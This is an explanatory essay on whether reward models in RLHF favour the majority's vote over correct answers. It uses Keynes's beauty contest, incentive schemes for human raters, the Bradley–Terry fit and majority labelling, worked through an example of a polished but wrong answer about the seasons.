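# Do reward models trained on human preferences favour the majority's choice over the best answer? Keynes's beauty contest as a test

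## Keynes's newspaper contest and how preference training works

Preference training uses people's judgements of an AI language model's responses to shape the model. Developers show people two responses to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second network, the reward model, on these choices so that it can give any response a numerical score, and they adjust the language model until its responses score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became widely known with ChatGPT in 2022, and developers still rely on it for work that no program can mark right or wrong, such as advice, explanation and most kinds of writing.

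The scores come from votes, and voters can choose the wrong answer, as any jury can. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the British economist John Maynard Keynes described a more troubling case, a newspaper competition that people win by picking what the other entrants will pick. He argued that professional investors were doing something very similar. The question is whether preference training also rewards the people who vote, the reward model or the language model for anticipating the crowd instead of being right.

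A reward model tends to favour the majority's choice even where the majority is wrong, because developers fit it to people's votes and have no separate record of the truth. Keynes described a further problem, in which people know better but have a reason to hide it. Preference training has this problem only if someone or something gains by matching the others and also helps to determine the result by its own choice. A voter whose pay depends on agreeing with other voters meets both conditions. The reward model does not, because people vote before developers fit it. The language model is a middle case. Training pushes it towards responses that the reward model scores highly, but it affects future votes only by supplying the responses that people will compare next.

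### The investor who will not pay 25

In Keynes's contest, newspaper readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. At the first degree of play, an entrant picks the faces she herself finds prettiest. She does better at the second degree, where she asks which faces average opinion finds prettiest. At the third degree she is "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and Keynes believed that some people went on to the fourth, the fifth and beyond.

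When entrants move from the second degree to the third, a face that few people like can win. Suppose most entrants privately like face 12, but nearly everyone thinks the others like face 40. A second-degree entrant who judges private tastes correctly picks 12. Third-degree entrants pick 40, and if there are enough of them, 40 wins even though hardly anyone likes it.

Keynes gave a numerical example of the investor's version of the contest. An investor believes that a share's prospects justify a price of 30 and can buy it today for 25. If the investor also expects the market to value the share at 20 in three months, buying now is not sensible, however sound the estimate of 30 may be. Even someone who means to keep the share for good would do better to wait and pay 20. So an expert's knowledge of the business, which ought to move the price towards 30, does not affect the price while the expert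 expects the market to move the other way.

Keynes argued that this behaviour was "not the outcome of a wrong-headed propensity" but a result of how the market worked. By his account, people had once mostly owned the businesses they ran, and a decision to invest was more or less irrevocable, so they had little reason to ask each day what someone else would pay for the business. Then ownership separated from management, which left many shares with people who had no special knowledge of the business, and stock exchanges began to revalue investments daily. Keynes compared the result to a farmer who checks his barometer, takes his capital out of farming that morning, and wonders whether to put it back later in the week. A holder who plans to sell in three months cares about the price somebody else will pay then. Professionals can play this game among themselves without a gullible public, just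 as people enjoy musical chairs while knowing that the chairs will run out.

Later readers disagree about how far institutions explain the contest. The economist Richard Thaler, in Chicago Booth's *Keynes’s ‘Beauty Contest’*, claims Keynes as a forerunner of behavioural finance, which explains market prices partly through investors' psychology. Esposito and Mastromatteo (2020), in *In the Long Run We Are All Herd*, think psychology matters little. They attribute the contest to the separation of ownership from management and the dominance of large institutional investors, and argue that it would occur even if nobody were biased. They admit that Keynes mixed the two kinds of explanation, and his chapter does say a good deal about nerves and "animal spirits". But the text supports their reading of the contest itself, since Keynes calls the behaviour an inevitable result of a market organised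 in that way. An analysis that applies the idea to AI training should therefore examine what each participant gains before considering anyone's biases.

Keynes called forecasting the psychology of the market "speculation" and forecasting what an asset will yield over its whole life "enterprise". He did not think speculation always dominated. He considered the objection that a skilled investor who ignores the crowd and buys on long-term estimates will make large profits in the end. He replied that such investors exist, and that markets differ greatly depending on whether they or the speculators predominate, but he thought the odds were against them. In his view, long-term estimates are harder to make than guesses about the crowd, and an investor who ignores short-term price swings needs ample resources and cannot rely much on borrowed money. Committees and boards also tend to regard such an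 investor as rash, even after a success.

A patient investor can profit from a correct estimate even if nobody else agrees with it, because a good business pays its owners an income whatever the crowd thinks. In the newspaper contest, an entrant who picks the prettiest face gains nothing unless the other entrants choose it too.

### What makes the contest refer to itself

The newspaper contest is self-referential because the prize depends on the other entrants' choices, the entrants know this, and their combined choices are the result they are trying to predict. All three conditions are necessary. If the prize went to whoever matched the choices of a panel of portrait painters, entrants would try to predict the painters' choices and ignore one another. If nobody knew how the prize worked, entrants would pick their own favourites, and the average would reflect their actual preferences. A reader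 who doesn't enter but bets a friend on which faces will win has to think about the entrants' choices as carefully as any entrant does, but does not affect the result.

Economists often model the contest with some reward for accuracy. In the common version used in *Price of Privacy in the Keynesian Beauty Contest* (2019), each player gains both from coordinating with the others and from guessing the true state of the world. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two, and so determines how closely the players resemble Keynes's contestants. Each player has a measurable effect on the average when there are finitely many players, but only an infinitesimal effect when there are infinitely many.

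Most students meet a different version, in which players guess a number from zero to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average guess. Thaler explains the reasoning in his Chicago Booth essay. If people guess at random, the average is 50, so a player who thinks one step ahead says 33, one who thinks two steps ahead says 22, and so on down to zero, the only guess that nobody would want to change if everybody made it. Real players stop well short of zero. When Thaler put the puzzle to readers of the *Financial Times* in 2015, the average of 583 guesses was 17.3 and the winning guess was 12. In 1997, with 1,382 entrants, the average was 18.9 and the winning guess was 13.

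*Beauty Contested*, a paper on how much of Keynes's contest such experiments preserve, points out that everyone in the number game can reason their way to zero and win, whereas Keynes's players cannot all win and have to outwit one another. A more important difference for this report is that the number game has no prettiest face, so nobody has to vote against a true belief to win. The game therefore measures how many steps ahead people think, but not whether this kind of contest hides the truth.

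Rewarding people for predicting others' answers need not lead them away from the truth. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) relayed an idea for forecasting tournaments on questions that will take most of a century to settle, such as whether nuclear war will destroy civilisation by 2100. The organisers would isolate many teams from one another, ask each to predict what the others will guess, and give the prize to the team closest to the average. Teams that cannot confer share little besides the evidence, so it is a natural basis for their guesses. It would be a less reliable one if the teams also shared a misconception.

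### From votes to a trained model

Preference training starts with a language model that can already follow a request. For each prompt, developers sample two or more responses. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert advises sampling from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models respond differently and votes on one model's responses are a weaker guide to another's.

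Raters then vote on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt. They say which response is better, often on a graded scale that developers later reduce to a choice between the two. For the most popular models, according to Lambert, the raters belong to professional workforces. Data companies often organise the work, following detailed instructions agreed with the buyer beforehand, and deliver the votes in weekly batches. A smaller contract, worth about half a million dollars, might run for six weeks. Lambert cautions that the winning response is often only better than the alternative, not correct in any absolute sense, and that sometimes both are wrong.

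After collecting the votes, developers adjust the reward model until the responses that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. They usually do this with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that relates the gap between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers one response to the other. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes explicit, the network approximates human preference and not the true reward, which nobody observes. Treating the score as a measure of quality requires the further assumption, described in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), that combining raters' answers recovers the true signal where they disagree. The paper argues that votes reflect stable preferences more in some tasks and for some raters than others, and that the field has no good tools yet for telling which.

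The last step trains the language model itself, which is called the policy at this stage. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a core objective with two parts, a proxy for human preferences and a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Raters do not need to vote during this step because the reward model takes their place.

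Many developers would rather avoid reward models trained on preferences where they can. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this stage of training, recommends making a task checkable by a program if at all possible, for example by testing whether the answer to a sum matches or whether software passes its tests. Such a reward resembles the income from a sound business because it depends on being right, whatever anybody thinks. The book grants that programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness, and that a learned reward model is useful there. Those are the tasks to which Keynes's comparison has some relevance.

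### One split vote

Suppose a user asks why summers are warmer than winters, and ten raters compare two responses. The first has four polished, friendly paragraphs, with a good passage on the length of the day, but it contains the false claim that summer comes when the Earth is nearer to the Sun. The second is two plain sentences explaining that the Earth's axis tilts, so each hemisphere has steeper sunlight and longer days for half of the year. Seven raters miss the error and vote for the polished response, while three catch it and vote for the plain one. The vote share, the fraction of raters who prefer one response to the other, is 70 per cent for the polished response and 30 per cent for the correct one.

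All ten raters vote honestly for the response that seems better to them, which is play at Keynes's first degree, but most of them are mistaken. A reward model fit to this vote and many others like it will tend to score the polished but wrong response higher, even though no rater voted strategically. That score accurately predicts what raters prefer, so it corresponds to Keynes's second degree, a correct estimate of average opinion. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues more generally that evaluators who cannot observe the truth directly can at best give honest feedback based on their own best guess. If they are fallible, the resulting reward may diverge substantially from a reward for truthful answers.

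If the raters' pay depended on agreement, as in a beauty contest, one of the three who caught the error might assume that most people believe the story about distance and vote for the polished response anyway. That rater would be like the investor who thinks the share is worth 30 but will not pay 25 for it. If all three reasoned this way, the vote would be ten to nothing, and the developers would lose the only sign in their data that anyone had noticed a mistake.

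### Who the contestant would be

No published work appears to have applied Keynes's contest to reward models, so the comparison is an analogy that still needs testing. *Crowd & Prejudice* (2012), a related paper on labelling data without reference answers, imagines teaching assistants who expect a reward for agreeing with one another about exam grades. If they believe the others favour neat handwriting or long words, they have a motive to favour them too. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports an experiment in which chatbots played the number-game version of the contest. Early versions of ChatGPT and Claude both guessed 50, as if nobody else were thinking ahead. This result has no bearing on how developers trained those models.

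*The Ordinal Annotation Game* (Pinitas, 2026), a small study of people who label perceptions and feelings in real time, comes closest to the present question. It treats the labellers as players coordinating on what they expect the group to say, although none of them sees anyone else's labels. Twenty people tracked changes in a colour and in a tone, and five researchers tracked how engaging some video-game clips were. On colours and tones, people who changed their labels more often agreed more with the majority (the slopes were 0.63 and 0.57). On engagement, they agreed less (the slope was about −0.98). Disagreement on the vaguer task may well have a structure, though five labellers are very few. But the result is not evidence that anyone was guessing what the group would say, because five people honestly reporting different impressions could produce the same reversal. Pinitas also does not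 estimate the part of the model that represents the wish to agree.

Preference training offers three candidates for the part of contestant, though the word "pay" has to stretch to cover two of them.

| Candidate | Who or what pays it | What earns the pay | Can it affect the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | A data company or the developer, in money | Comparing responses; on some terms, also matching other raters or a reference label | Yes: each vote is part of the vote share |
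| Reward model | The developer's fitting procedure, through a lower prediction error | Predicting which response raters preferred | No: the votes come first |
| Policy | The reward model, through its scores | Producing responses that score well without moving far from the starting behaviour | Not the votes already cast, but it supplies responses for the next batch |

The reward model resembles a reader who bets on the contest without entering it. According to the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, its developers train it to classify preferences accurately, not for the quality of the resulting policy. It has to predict the crowd's choices but cannot influence them, and it has no vote of its own to change to match the majority.

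The policy is closer to a contestant in Keynes's contest. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models AI systems as speakers that earn a reward when a human evaluator selects their response, so their reward depends on other people's choices. A policy may also have information that most raters lack. If its earlier training left it able to explain the tilt of the Earth's axis, a reward model that prefers the polished error can still push it towards the error, much as the market pushes Keynes's investor to act against his belief that an investment is worth 30. But Keynes's contestants all try to predict one another's predictions, and the policy and the raters don't. The policy faces a fixed scoring rule until developers collect new votes. When they do, the policy affects which responses the raters see, but the raters still decide which is better.

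The rater is the only remaining candidate, and the only one with an opinion to conceal, colleagues to anticipate and a vote that counts. In a group of ten, one changed vote moves the vote share by ten percentage points. Whether a rater is a contestant depends on the terms of the work. Someone who earns the same however the others vote gains nothing by predicting their votes instead of giving their own judgement. Some developers may instead test raters against gold-standard labels, which are answers fixed in advance. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses this as one of several options. The three raters who caught the error about the Sun would then match the label only if the person who wrote it had caught the error too.

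## What raters are asked and paid to do

Developers usually ask raters which of two responses is better. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that this question typically comes with limited instructions, so raters largely decide for themselves what counts as better. In one of their illustrations, a user complains of tiredness and poor concentration. Raters may pick different replies depending on whether they care most about accuracy, getting the user to see a doctor, or calming the user down. If they are paid a flat rate, they have no reason to consider what other raters would pick, so they follow their own judgment, which is the first degree in Keynes's beauty contest.

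Some raters seem to work on roughly those terms. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a newspaper report on people who rate Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic. According to the workers, pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters". An hourly wage does not depend on any single vote, although a supervisor might still consider how often a rater agrees with others when deciding whom to keep.

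Raters who vote honestly can still judge poorly. People often answer survey questions when they have no real opinion, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* finds signs of this in preference data. Removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Raters who work under the same conditions may also make the same mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes this as a plausible and testable hypothesis, and notes that ten votes correlated in this way would count for less than ten independent ones. Raters may also lack expertise. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google asked raters to judge the parts of a prompt that they understood, and said that ratings covered style and format as well as content. Someone who knows no astronomy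 could follow that instruction and reward the polished answer about summer for its layout.

Any of these could add to the seven raters who preferred the polished response. But the three who caught the error still vote for the plain one, and their votes remain in the developer's data.

Flat pay also has a drawback, since it doesn't reward effort, and this helps explain why anyone would pay for agreement. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 ways of paying people for answers that nobody can verify, observes that a purely self-interested respondent on flat pay has no reason to put effort into checking claims. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, expect unmonitored raters to slip into answering at random to save effort. Employers would like to reward careful work, but most preference pairs have no answer key,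 so other raters' votes are the obvious substitute.

### Paying raters to match a colleague

Suppose a data company pays a rater 1 for matching the vote of a randomly chosen colleague and nothing for failing to match. The workforce is large and splits 70/30 in favour of the polished response. A rater who has noticed the false claim about the Earth's distance from the Sun can expect 0.7 for voting polished and 0.3 for voting correctly. Honesty costs that rater more than half the expected pay. (In a group of only ten it costs slightly more, because seven of the rater's nine colleagues prefer the polished response, and the two figures become 0.78 and 0.22.)

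If every informed rater responds to this incentive, the 30 per cent disappear from the data and everyone earns the full amount. A company that measures quality by agreement would record an improvement.

An informed rater might still vote honestly out of conscience, if doing so were worth more than 0.4 to them. Alternatively, the company could compare some votes with a correct reference label instead of a colleague's vote. If it checks a share s of votes this way, a correct vote earns s + 0.3(1 − s) on average and a polished vote earns 0.7(1 − s). Correct voting pays better once s exceeds two-sevenths, or about 29 per cent.

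Agreement payments can also hide something that most raters know. Suppose eight of the ten catch the error, but each of the eight thinks it is a popular myth that the others believe. If they all voted honestly, an informed rater would match seven of nine colleagues by choosing the plain response. Instead, all eight play at Keynes's third degree and choose the polished one, making the vote ten to nothing. Everybody earns the full payment, so nobody sees any sign that they misjudged the others.

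### What matching payments can bring out

Computer scientists call this arrangement output agreement. Its best-known use is the ESP game, in which two players see the same image, type words separately and score points when they type the same word. The game has produced labels for more than a hundred million images. In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (2014), Waggoner and Chen asked what knowledge such a game can reliably collect from players who want to score. Someone who recognises a woodcock may do better to type "bird", since the other player may not know the species.

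Their answer is common knowledge, meaning what both players know, what both know that both know, and so on without end. They prove that there is always an equilibrium in which each player gives the answer that would be correct given only common knowledge, and any player who deviates earns less. The proof assumes that two players answer the same question without communicating, and that their reward falls as their answers move further apart. It also assumes that the players start with the same probabilities and that each knows what the other can tell apart, but not necessarily what the other has seen.

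For the pair about summer, raters can all see that one response is longer and more polished, and can assume their colleagues see it too. The error is common knowledge only if every rater notices it and knows that the others do, so it isn't enough for one expert in the group to notice it.

Waggoner and Chen also prove that a payment rule can guarantee such an equilibrium on anything more specific than common knowledge only if it assumes something about how the players' information is related. Players can often settle into even worse equilibria, such as always giving the same answer without looking.

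One of their examples is close to the third-degree case above. It uses abstract symbols, but its probabilities fit two raters, an astronomer who spots every error and a teacher who spots some. In 40 per cent of cases the polished response is sound and should win. In 35 per cent it contains an error that only the astronomer notices, and in 25 per cent it contains one that both notice. The astronomer cannot tell which errors the teacher has seen. Both raters know these percentages, and both are paid only when their choices match.

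The teacher at first intends to vote honestly. When she sees no error, the chance that the polished response is sound is 0.40 out of 0.75, or 53 per cent, so she votes for it. When the astronomer finds an error, the chance that the teacher missed it is 0.35 out of 0.60, or 58 per cent, so he does better to vote for the polished response anyway. He votes for it whether or not it contains an error. The teacher can work this out, so she votes for it too, even when she sees an error.

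In a quarter of all cases, both raters have seen the error, and the teacher knows that the astronomer has seen it, yet both vote for the response that contains it. This result is worse than common knowledge would give, because both raters know from the start that the polished response is faulty 60 per cent of the time. Waggoner and Chen show that this kind of reasoning leads to the common-knowledge answer when players estimate an average, but can go wrong when they must name the most likely option, as raters do when they vote between two responses.

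Lehmann calls output-agreement schemes "disguised guessing games", but notes an exception that arises from the false-consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their opinions. A rater who catches the error and assumes that everyone else did will vote for the plain response to match them. In this case the bias protects the data, at least until the rater notices that these votes aren't earning pay.

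Real raters also have degrees of doubt, which makes payments for matching a colleague's report less stable. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies people who form an impression on a continuous scale but can report only "high" or "low". In its example, impressions centre on zero and the organiser asks for "high" above 0.1. Someone with an impression of 0.11 should say "high", but the chance that a colleague's impression also exceeds 0.1 is only about 48 per cent, so "low" pays better. Once people near the threshold start saying "low", the effective threshold rises, and people just above the new one have the same incentive, until everybody says "low". A threshold of exactly zero would hold, but any small disturbance would start it moving.

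Preference raters draw a similar line when they decide how serious an error must be before a polished response should lose. If colleagues usually let small errors pass, a rater paid for agreeing with them has reason to let slightly larger ones pass too.

### Mixed rewards for accuracy and agreement

An employer may base only part of a rater's pay on agreement with other raters. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) analyses a contest with this kind of mixed incentive. Each member of a large population picks a number and is rewarded for being close both to an unknown true value and to everyone else's numbers. The weight on matching others is r, and the weight on the truth is 1 − r. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also sees a private one. Both signals contain random errors.

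A player's best choice is (1 − r) times her own estimate of the truth plus r times the average choice she expects from the others. Suppose the others put a weight k on their private signals and 1 − k on the public one. She cannot see their private signals, so her best guess at those is her own estimate of the truth. But she knows exactly what public signal they saw. The public signal is therefore useful to her twice, as evidence about the truth and as a forecast of what other people will do. In equilibrium her own weight on private information must also be k, and solving for it gives

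k = b(1 − r) / (a + b(1 − r)),

where a is the precision of the public signal and b that of the private signal. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so a more reliable signal has a higher precision.

| Weight on matching others (r) | Weight on private signal, equal precision | Weight on private signal, private four times as precise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
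| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

In preference labelling, length and polish can serve as the public signal if they give at least some indication of quality. A rater's own fact-check is the private signal. If the two signals are equally reliable and agreement isn't rewarded, the rater gives them equal weight. When agreement makes up 80 per cent of the reward, the weight on the fact-check falls from half to a sixth. With the same reward, even a fact-check four times as precise as the public signal gets less than half the weight.

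Hiring more raters does not correct this. Private errors cancel out in a large group, but everyone shares the error in the public signal, and a fraction 1 − k of it remains in the group's average. When the private and public signals are equally precise, that fraction is half if r is zero and about 83 per cent if r is 0.8. Morris and Shin stress that a group can overreact to public information in this way even if everyone in it is rational. They also find that improving the public signal can leave people worse off, and is more likely to do so when their private information is good.

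The model concerns numbers on a continuous scale, and a vote between two responses is much coarser, so the model's weights indicate the direction of the effect but don't predict a vote share. In the all-or-nothing case above, an informed rater gives up the fact-check entirely.

### Guessing the client and guessing colleagues

In the best-documented early case of preference training, OpenAI chose raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers. The model was InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recounts that they compared applicants' rankings of responses with their own and scored applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts. One criterion was a soft cut-off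 at 75 per cent agreement with the researchers. The paper treats such raters as an extension of the designers' judgement.

An applicant who wanted that job had a reason to ask what OpenAI's researchers would choose. The other applicants' choices hardly mattered, except as a hint about the researchers' choices. As with the panel of portrait painters, an applicant may hide an opinion to please the judges, but the applicants' guesses about one another cannot change the verdict. An applicant who caught the error about summer had a motive to keep quiet if the researcher had missed it, and to give the correct answer if the researcher had caught it too.

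Companies still seem to check raters against an expert more often than against other raters. Liu and colleagues call expert monitoring the "current workhorse" of quality control in the industry. Nobody appears to have published how many preference-labelling contracts pay for agreement between raters, so much more is known about how the mechanism works in theory than about how common it is.

Checking raters against an expert is a weak test of care when opinion is divided. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer one response and 30 per cent prefer the other, and the expert's judgement is like a random draw from that population. A conscientious rater from the same population will agree with the expert 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and a rater who flips a coin will agree 50 per cent of the time. A rater who always picks the more popular response will agree 70 per cent of the time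 and so appear the most careful.

Liu and colleagues model careless raters as coin-flippers. They estimate that, on three of the four preference datasets they examined, an employer would need to inspect 100 to 500 of each rater's votes to tell careful from careless work. If a rater produces 1,000 votes a week, that would take so much expert time that the employer might as well have the experts do the labelling. Liu and colleagues propose showing raters some pairs twice and checking whether they give the same answer. This gives raters no reason to predict how anyone else would vote, and the three who caught the error could pass with honest votes. But a rater who always picks the longer response could also pass, because that rule gives the same answer each time.

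Employers can also mix in "golden questions", whose answers they already know. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, write that labelling currently relies on an honour code or cumbersome expert checks. They propose a base payment plus a bonus for raters who do well enough on golden questions, which should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary questions. In experiments on the recruitment platform Prolific, such questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the attention checks common in surveys.

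The researchers used a reward model to help choose their golden questions. This makes sense for catching people who click at random, but reward models are trained on earlier raters' votes. If nearly all those raters shared a misconception, the model could assign high confidence to the wrong answer, and the bonus would go to people who agreed with the earlier raters. Even so, this would lack the circularity of Keynes's contest, because current raters could not influence the answer they were trying to match.

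Evidence that workers hide their opinions comes mostly from other kinds of data labelling. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025. In some, workers said clients frowned on subjective answers, and that departing from instructions led to rejected payments and penalties across the platform. Others describe workers in poorer countries who set aside their own cultural knowledge to guess "what the requester wants" because they feared not being paid. The review concludes that consensus is "manufactured through the refusal to pay for dissent".

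That conclusion is strongly worded, and the review argues throughout against treating disagreement as error. But the workers' accounts support the claim that penalties can change what people report. The workers mainly describe guessing what the client wants, and someone trying to work out what a company in California wants to hear may never think about the other workers.

If the client judges quality by agreement among raters, pleasing the client means predicting what other raters will choose, while they try to predict everyone else. Munir and colleagues report that low disagreement with other raters is among the usual measures of whether a worker is suitable, along with past accuracy and speed. If raters must do well on that measure to keep getting work, it can have the same effect as the payment of 1 for a match, even if they are paid by the hour.

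A company can also remove dissent by dropping raters who often disagree with the rest. The three who caught the error may then be gone before the next batch, even if everyone votes honestly. The make-up of the group does affect verdicts. In one study that the review describes, changing the members of a simulated jury altered 14 per cent of decisions about whether comments were toxic.

### When thinking about others helps

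Thinking about other people's answers does not always make raters less accurate. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested a range of social and financial incentives on online workers analysing a website's content. Workers gave more accurate answers when the researchers asked them to think about their peers' responses and tied money to it. Most of the other incentives had weak effects.

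A plausible explanation is that the question made people read more carefully. If any careful reader can find the correct answer, it is also a good guess at what other careful readers will say. The result therefore counts against the claim that rewarding raters for anticipating others must corrupt the data. It is less reassuring about polished errors that most people miss, because a rater who catches one knows something the others probably don't.

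Lehmann describes a 2021 trial by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people made forecasts. Some received no reward for accuracy. Others learned that they would earn most by predicting the answers of a group of proven forecasters, and their forecasts were significantly more accurate. Lehmann points out that they may have assumed the proven forecasters were closer to the truth than they were themselves. If so, they had good reason to look for the truth. The rater who caught the error lacks that reason, because the people to match are worse informed.

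Other researchers have tried to design payments that reward only informative agreement. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposed paying a rater for matching a colleague on one task, minus the agreement expected from how often each of them gives each answer on other tasks. Two raters who always say "good" agree every time, but their expected agreement is also 100 per cent, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. If good and bad items are equally common and two honest raters are each right 80 per cent of the time, they agree on 68 per cent of items, against 50 per cent expected by chance, and earn 0.18 per item on average.

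Under this rule, working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium in the model pays raters more. The guarantee assumes that each rater does several tasks, that each task has two possible answers, and that a rater who makes an effort is right at least half the time. Frongillo and colleagues find that the rule is more robust than plain output agreement when raters' impressions vary by degree, although the organiser often has little control over where raters draw the line between the two answers.

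The pair about summer falls outside the guarantee, because 70 per cent of raters get it wrong. Suppose the company shuffles the order of the responses, so that raters choose the first one about half the time. Chance agreement is then 0.5. An informed rater expects 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for choosing the polished response and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 for choosing the correct one. The difference is 0.4, the same as under the simple payment for matching.

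Shuffling also hides a shared habit of voting for the longer response. The longer response comes first only half the time, so two raters with this habit do not appear to be repeating one answer. They agree on every pair of responses and earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each time, well above the 0.18 that the two honest raters earned. Dasgupta and Ghosh's model leaves out such shared cues. Frongillo and colleagues mention the general problem and give the example of graders who base their marks on an essay's first word. Lehmann advises against using this family of payment rules in practice yet, because there is little evidence that they work and most are too complicated to explain to the people they are supposed to motivate.

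## How votes on a pair of responses become a reward

Developers fit the reward model to raters' votes, whatever terms the raters work on. The usual method trains the model to predict the share of votes each response gets. The majority's choice replaces that share only if developers take a further step. They often do this by collapsing several votes into one label or by choosing the reward model that most often picks the winner.

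### What the best-fitting score records

Only the difference between two responses' scores matters in a comparison. Call this reward gap d, the polished response's score minus the plain one's. The Bradley–Terry model converts the gap into a predicted chance that a rater prefers the polished response:

σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a gap of −2 gives 12 per cent.

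During fitting, every vote adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the chance that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If a fraction p of raters prefer the polished response, the average penalty, or loss, is

L(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)).

The slope of this loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p. While the predicted chance is below the vote share, widening the gap lowers the loss. Once it is above the vote share, narrowing the gap does. The loss is therefore lowest where the two are equal, which happens at

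d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

For the pair about summer, p is 0.7 and the best gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of the polished response. The votes balance at this gap because a vote has more effect when the model gave it a lower probability. Each of the seven votes for the polished response pushes the gap up with a force of 0.3, and each of the three votes against it pushes the gap down with a force of 0.7, so each side adds up to 2.1. A model with a gap of 3 would give the polished response a 95 per cent chance and have an average loss of 0.95, compared with 0.69 for a model that gave each response a 50 per cent chance and 0.61 for the best fit.

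So the reward model scores the wrong answer higher, and only the votes of the three raters who caught the error limit the gap. If agreement payments had persuaded those three to vote with the others, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, without limit. If just one of the ten had still voted for the right answer, the gap would be held to 2.2. The gap's effect on the policy also depends on the optimisation strength β, which sets how hard training pushes towards high-scoring responses.

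In Keynes's terms, the score is a second-degree estimate, and the fitting procedure optimizes only its accuracy, regardless of which response wins. If the vote were 30/70, the best-fitting gap between the two scores would be −0.85.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that, in general, the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the distance between actual and predicted vote shares. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two match. The best fit therefore reproduces every vote share if some set of scores can. Such scores always exist for a single divided pair, but they may not for a larger set of responses. The best fit then only approximates the vote shares, and in some settings it ranks responses by their average chance of being preferred, known as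 the Borda count.

### What a vote share leaves out

We can tell from a gap of 0.85 that 30 per cent of votes went to the plain response, but not why. The gap would be the same if nobody had noticed the error and three raters in ten liked short answers, or if every rater were torn and had a 70 per cent chance of choosing the polished response. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that one cannot recover the distribution of preferences in a mixed group from pairwise votes. Doing so would require rankings of three or more responses.

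Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated what can happen when a model treats such a group as one person. One simulated rater liked iced coffee and the other liked it hot. The simulation repeatedly picked one of them at random to compare two cups at random temperatures, and recorded the choice but not who made it. A model tuned on these choices, as though one person had made them all, learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater liked.

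They found the same pattern with a small language model and two simulated raters, one favouring short sentences and the other long ones. The tuned model produced medium-length sentences much more often than either of the models simulating the raters. An unpopular option won, as can happen in Keynes's contest, but both raters reported their own tastes rather than guessing each other's.

### Majority labels

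When developers have several votes on a pair, they could give the reward model all of them, but according to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), standard practice is to use only the majority vote. A three-to-two vote therefore produces the same label as a five-to-nothing vote.

Suppose a developer has many pairs like the one about summer and asks five raters, drawn at random each time, to vote on each. The chance that at least three of the five prefer the polished response is

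10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

The polished response is labelled the better one in 83.7 per cent of these pairs, though only 70 per cent of raters prefer it, so the best-fitting reward gap rises from 0.85 to 1.64.

| Raters per pair | Pairs in which the polished response gets the label | Best-fitting reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 1.29 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 1.64 |
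| 9 | 90.1% | 2.21 |
| 25 | 98.3% | 4.03 |

Hiring more raters gives a more precise estimate of the 70 per cent if the developer keeps the individual votes, but with majority labels it pushes the share of labels favouring the majority's choice towards 100 per cent. This would help if 70 per cent of raters had caught the error, because the labels would then favour the correct response more strongly than the raters did (the idea behind the jury theorem). Majority labels are therefore useful for removing careless mistakes that raters make independently. They do harm where most raters share a misconception, because the informed minority's votes are then removed as if they were careless mistakes.

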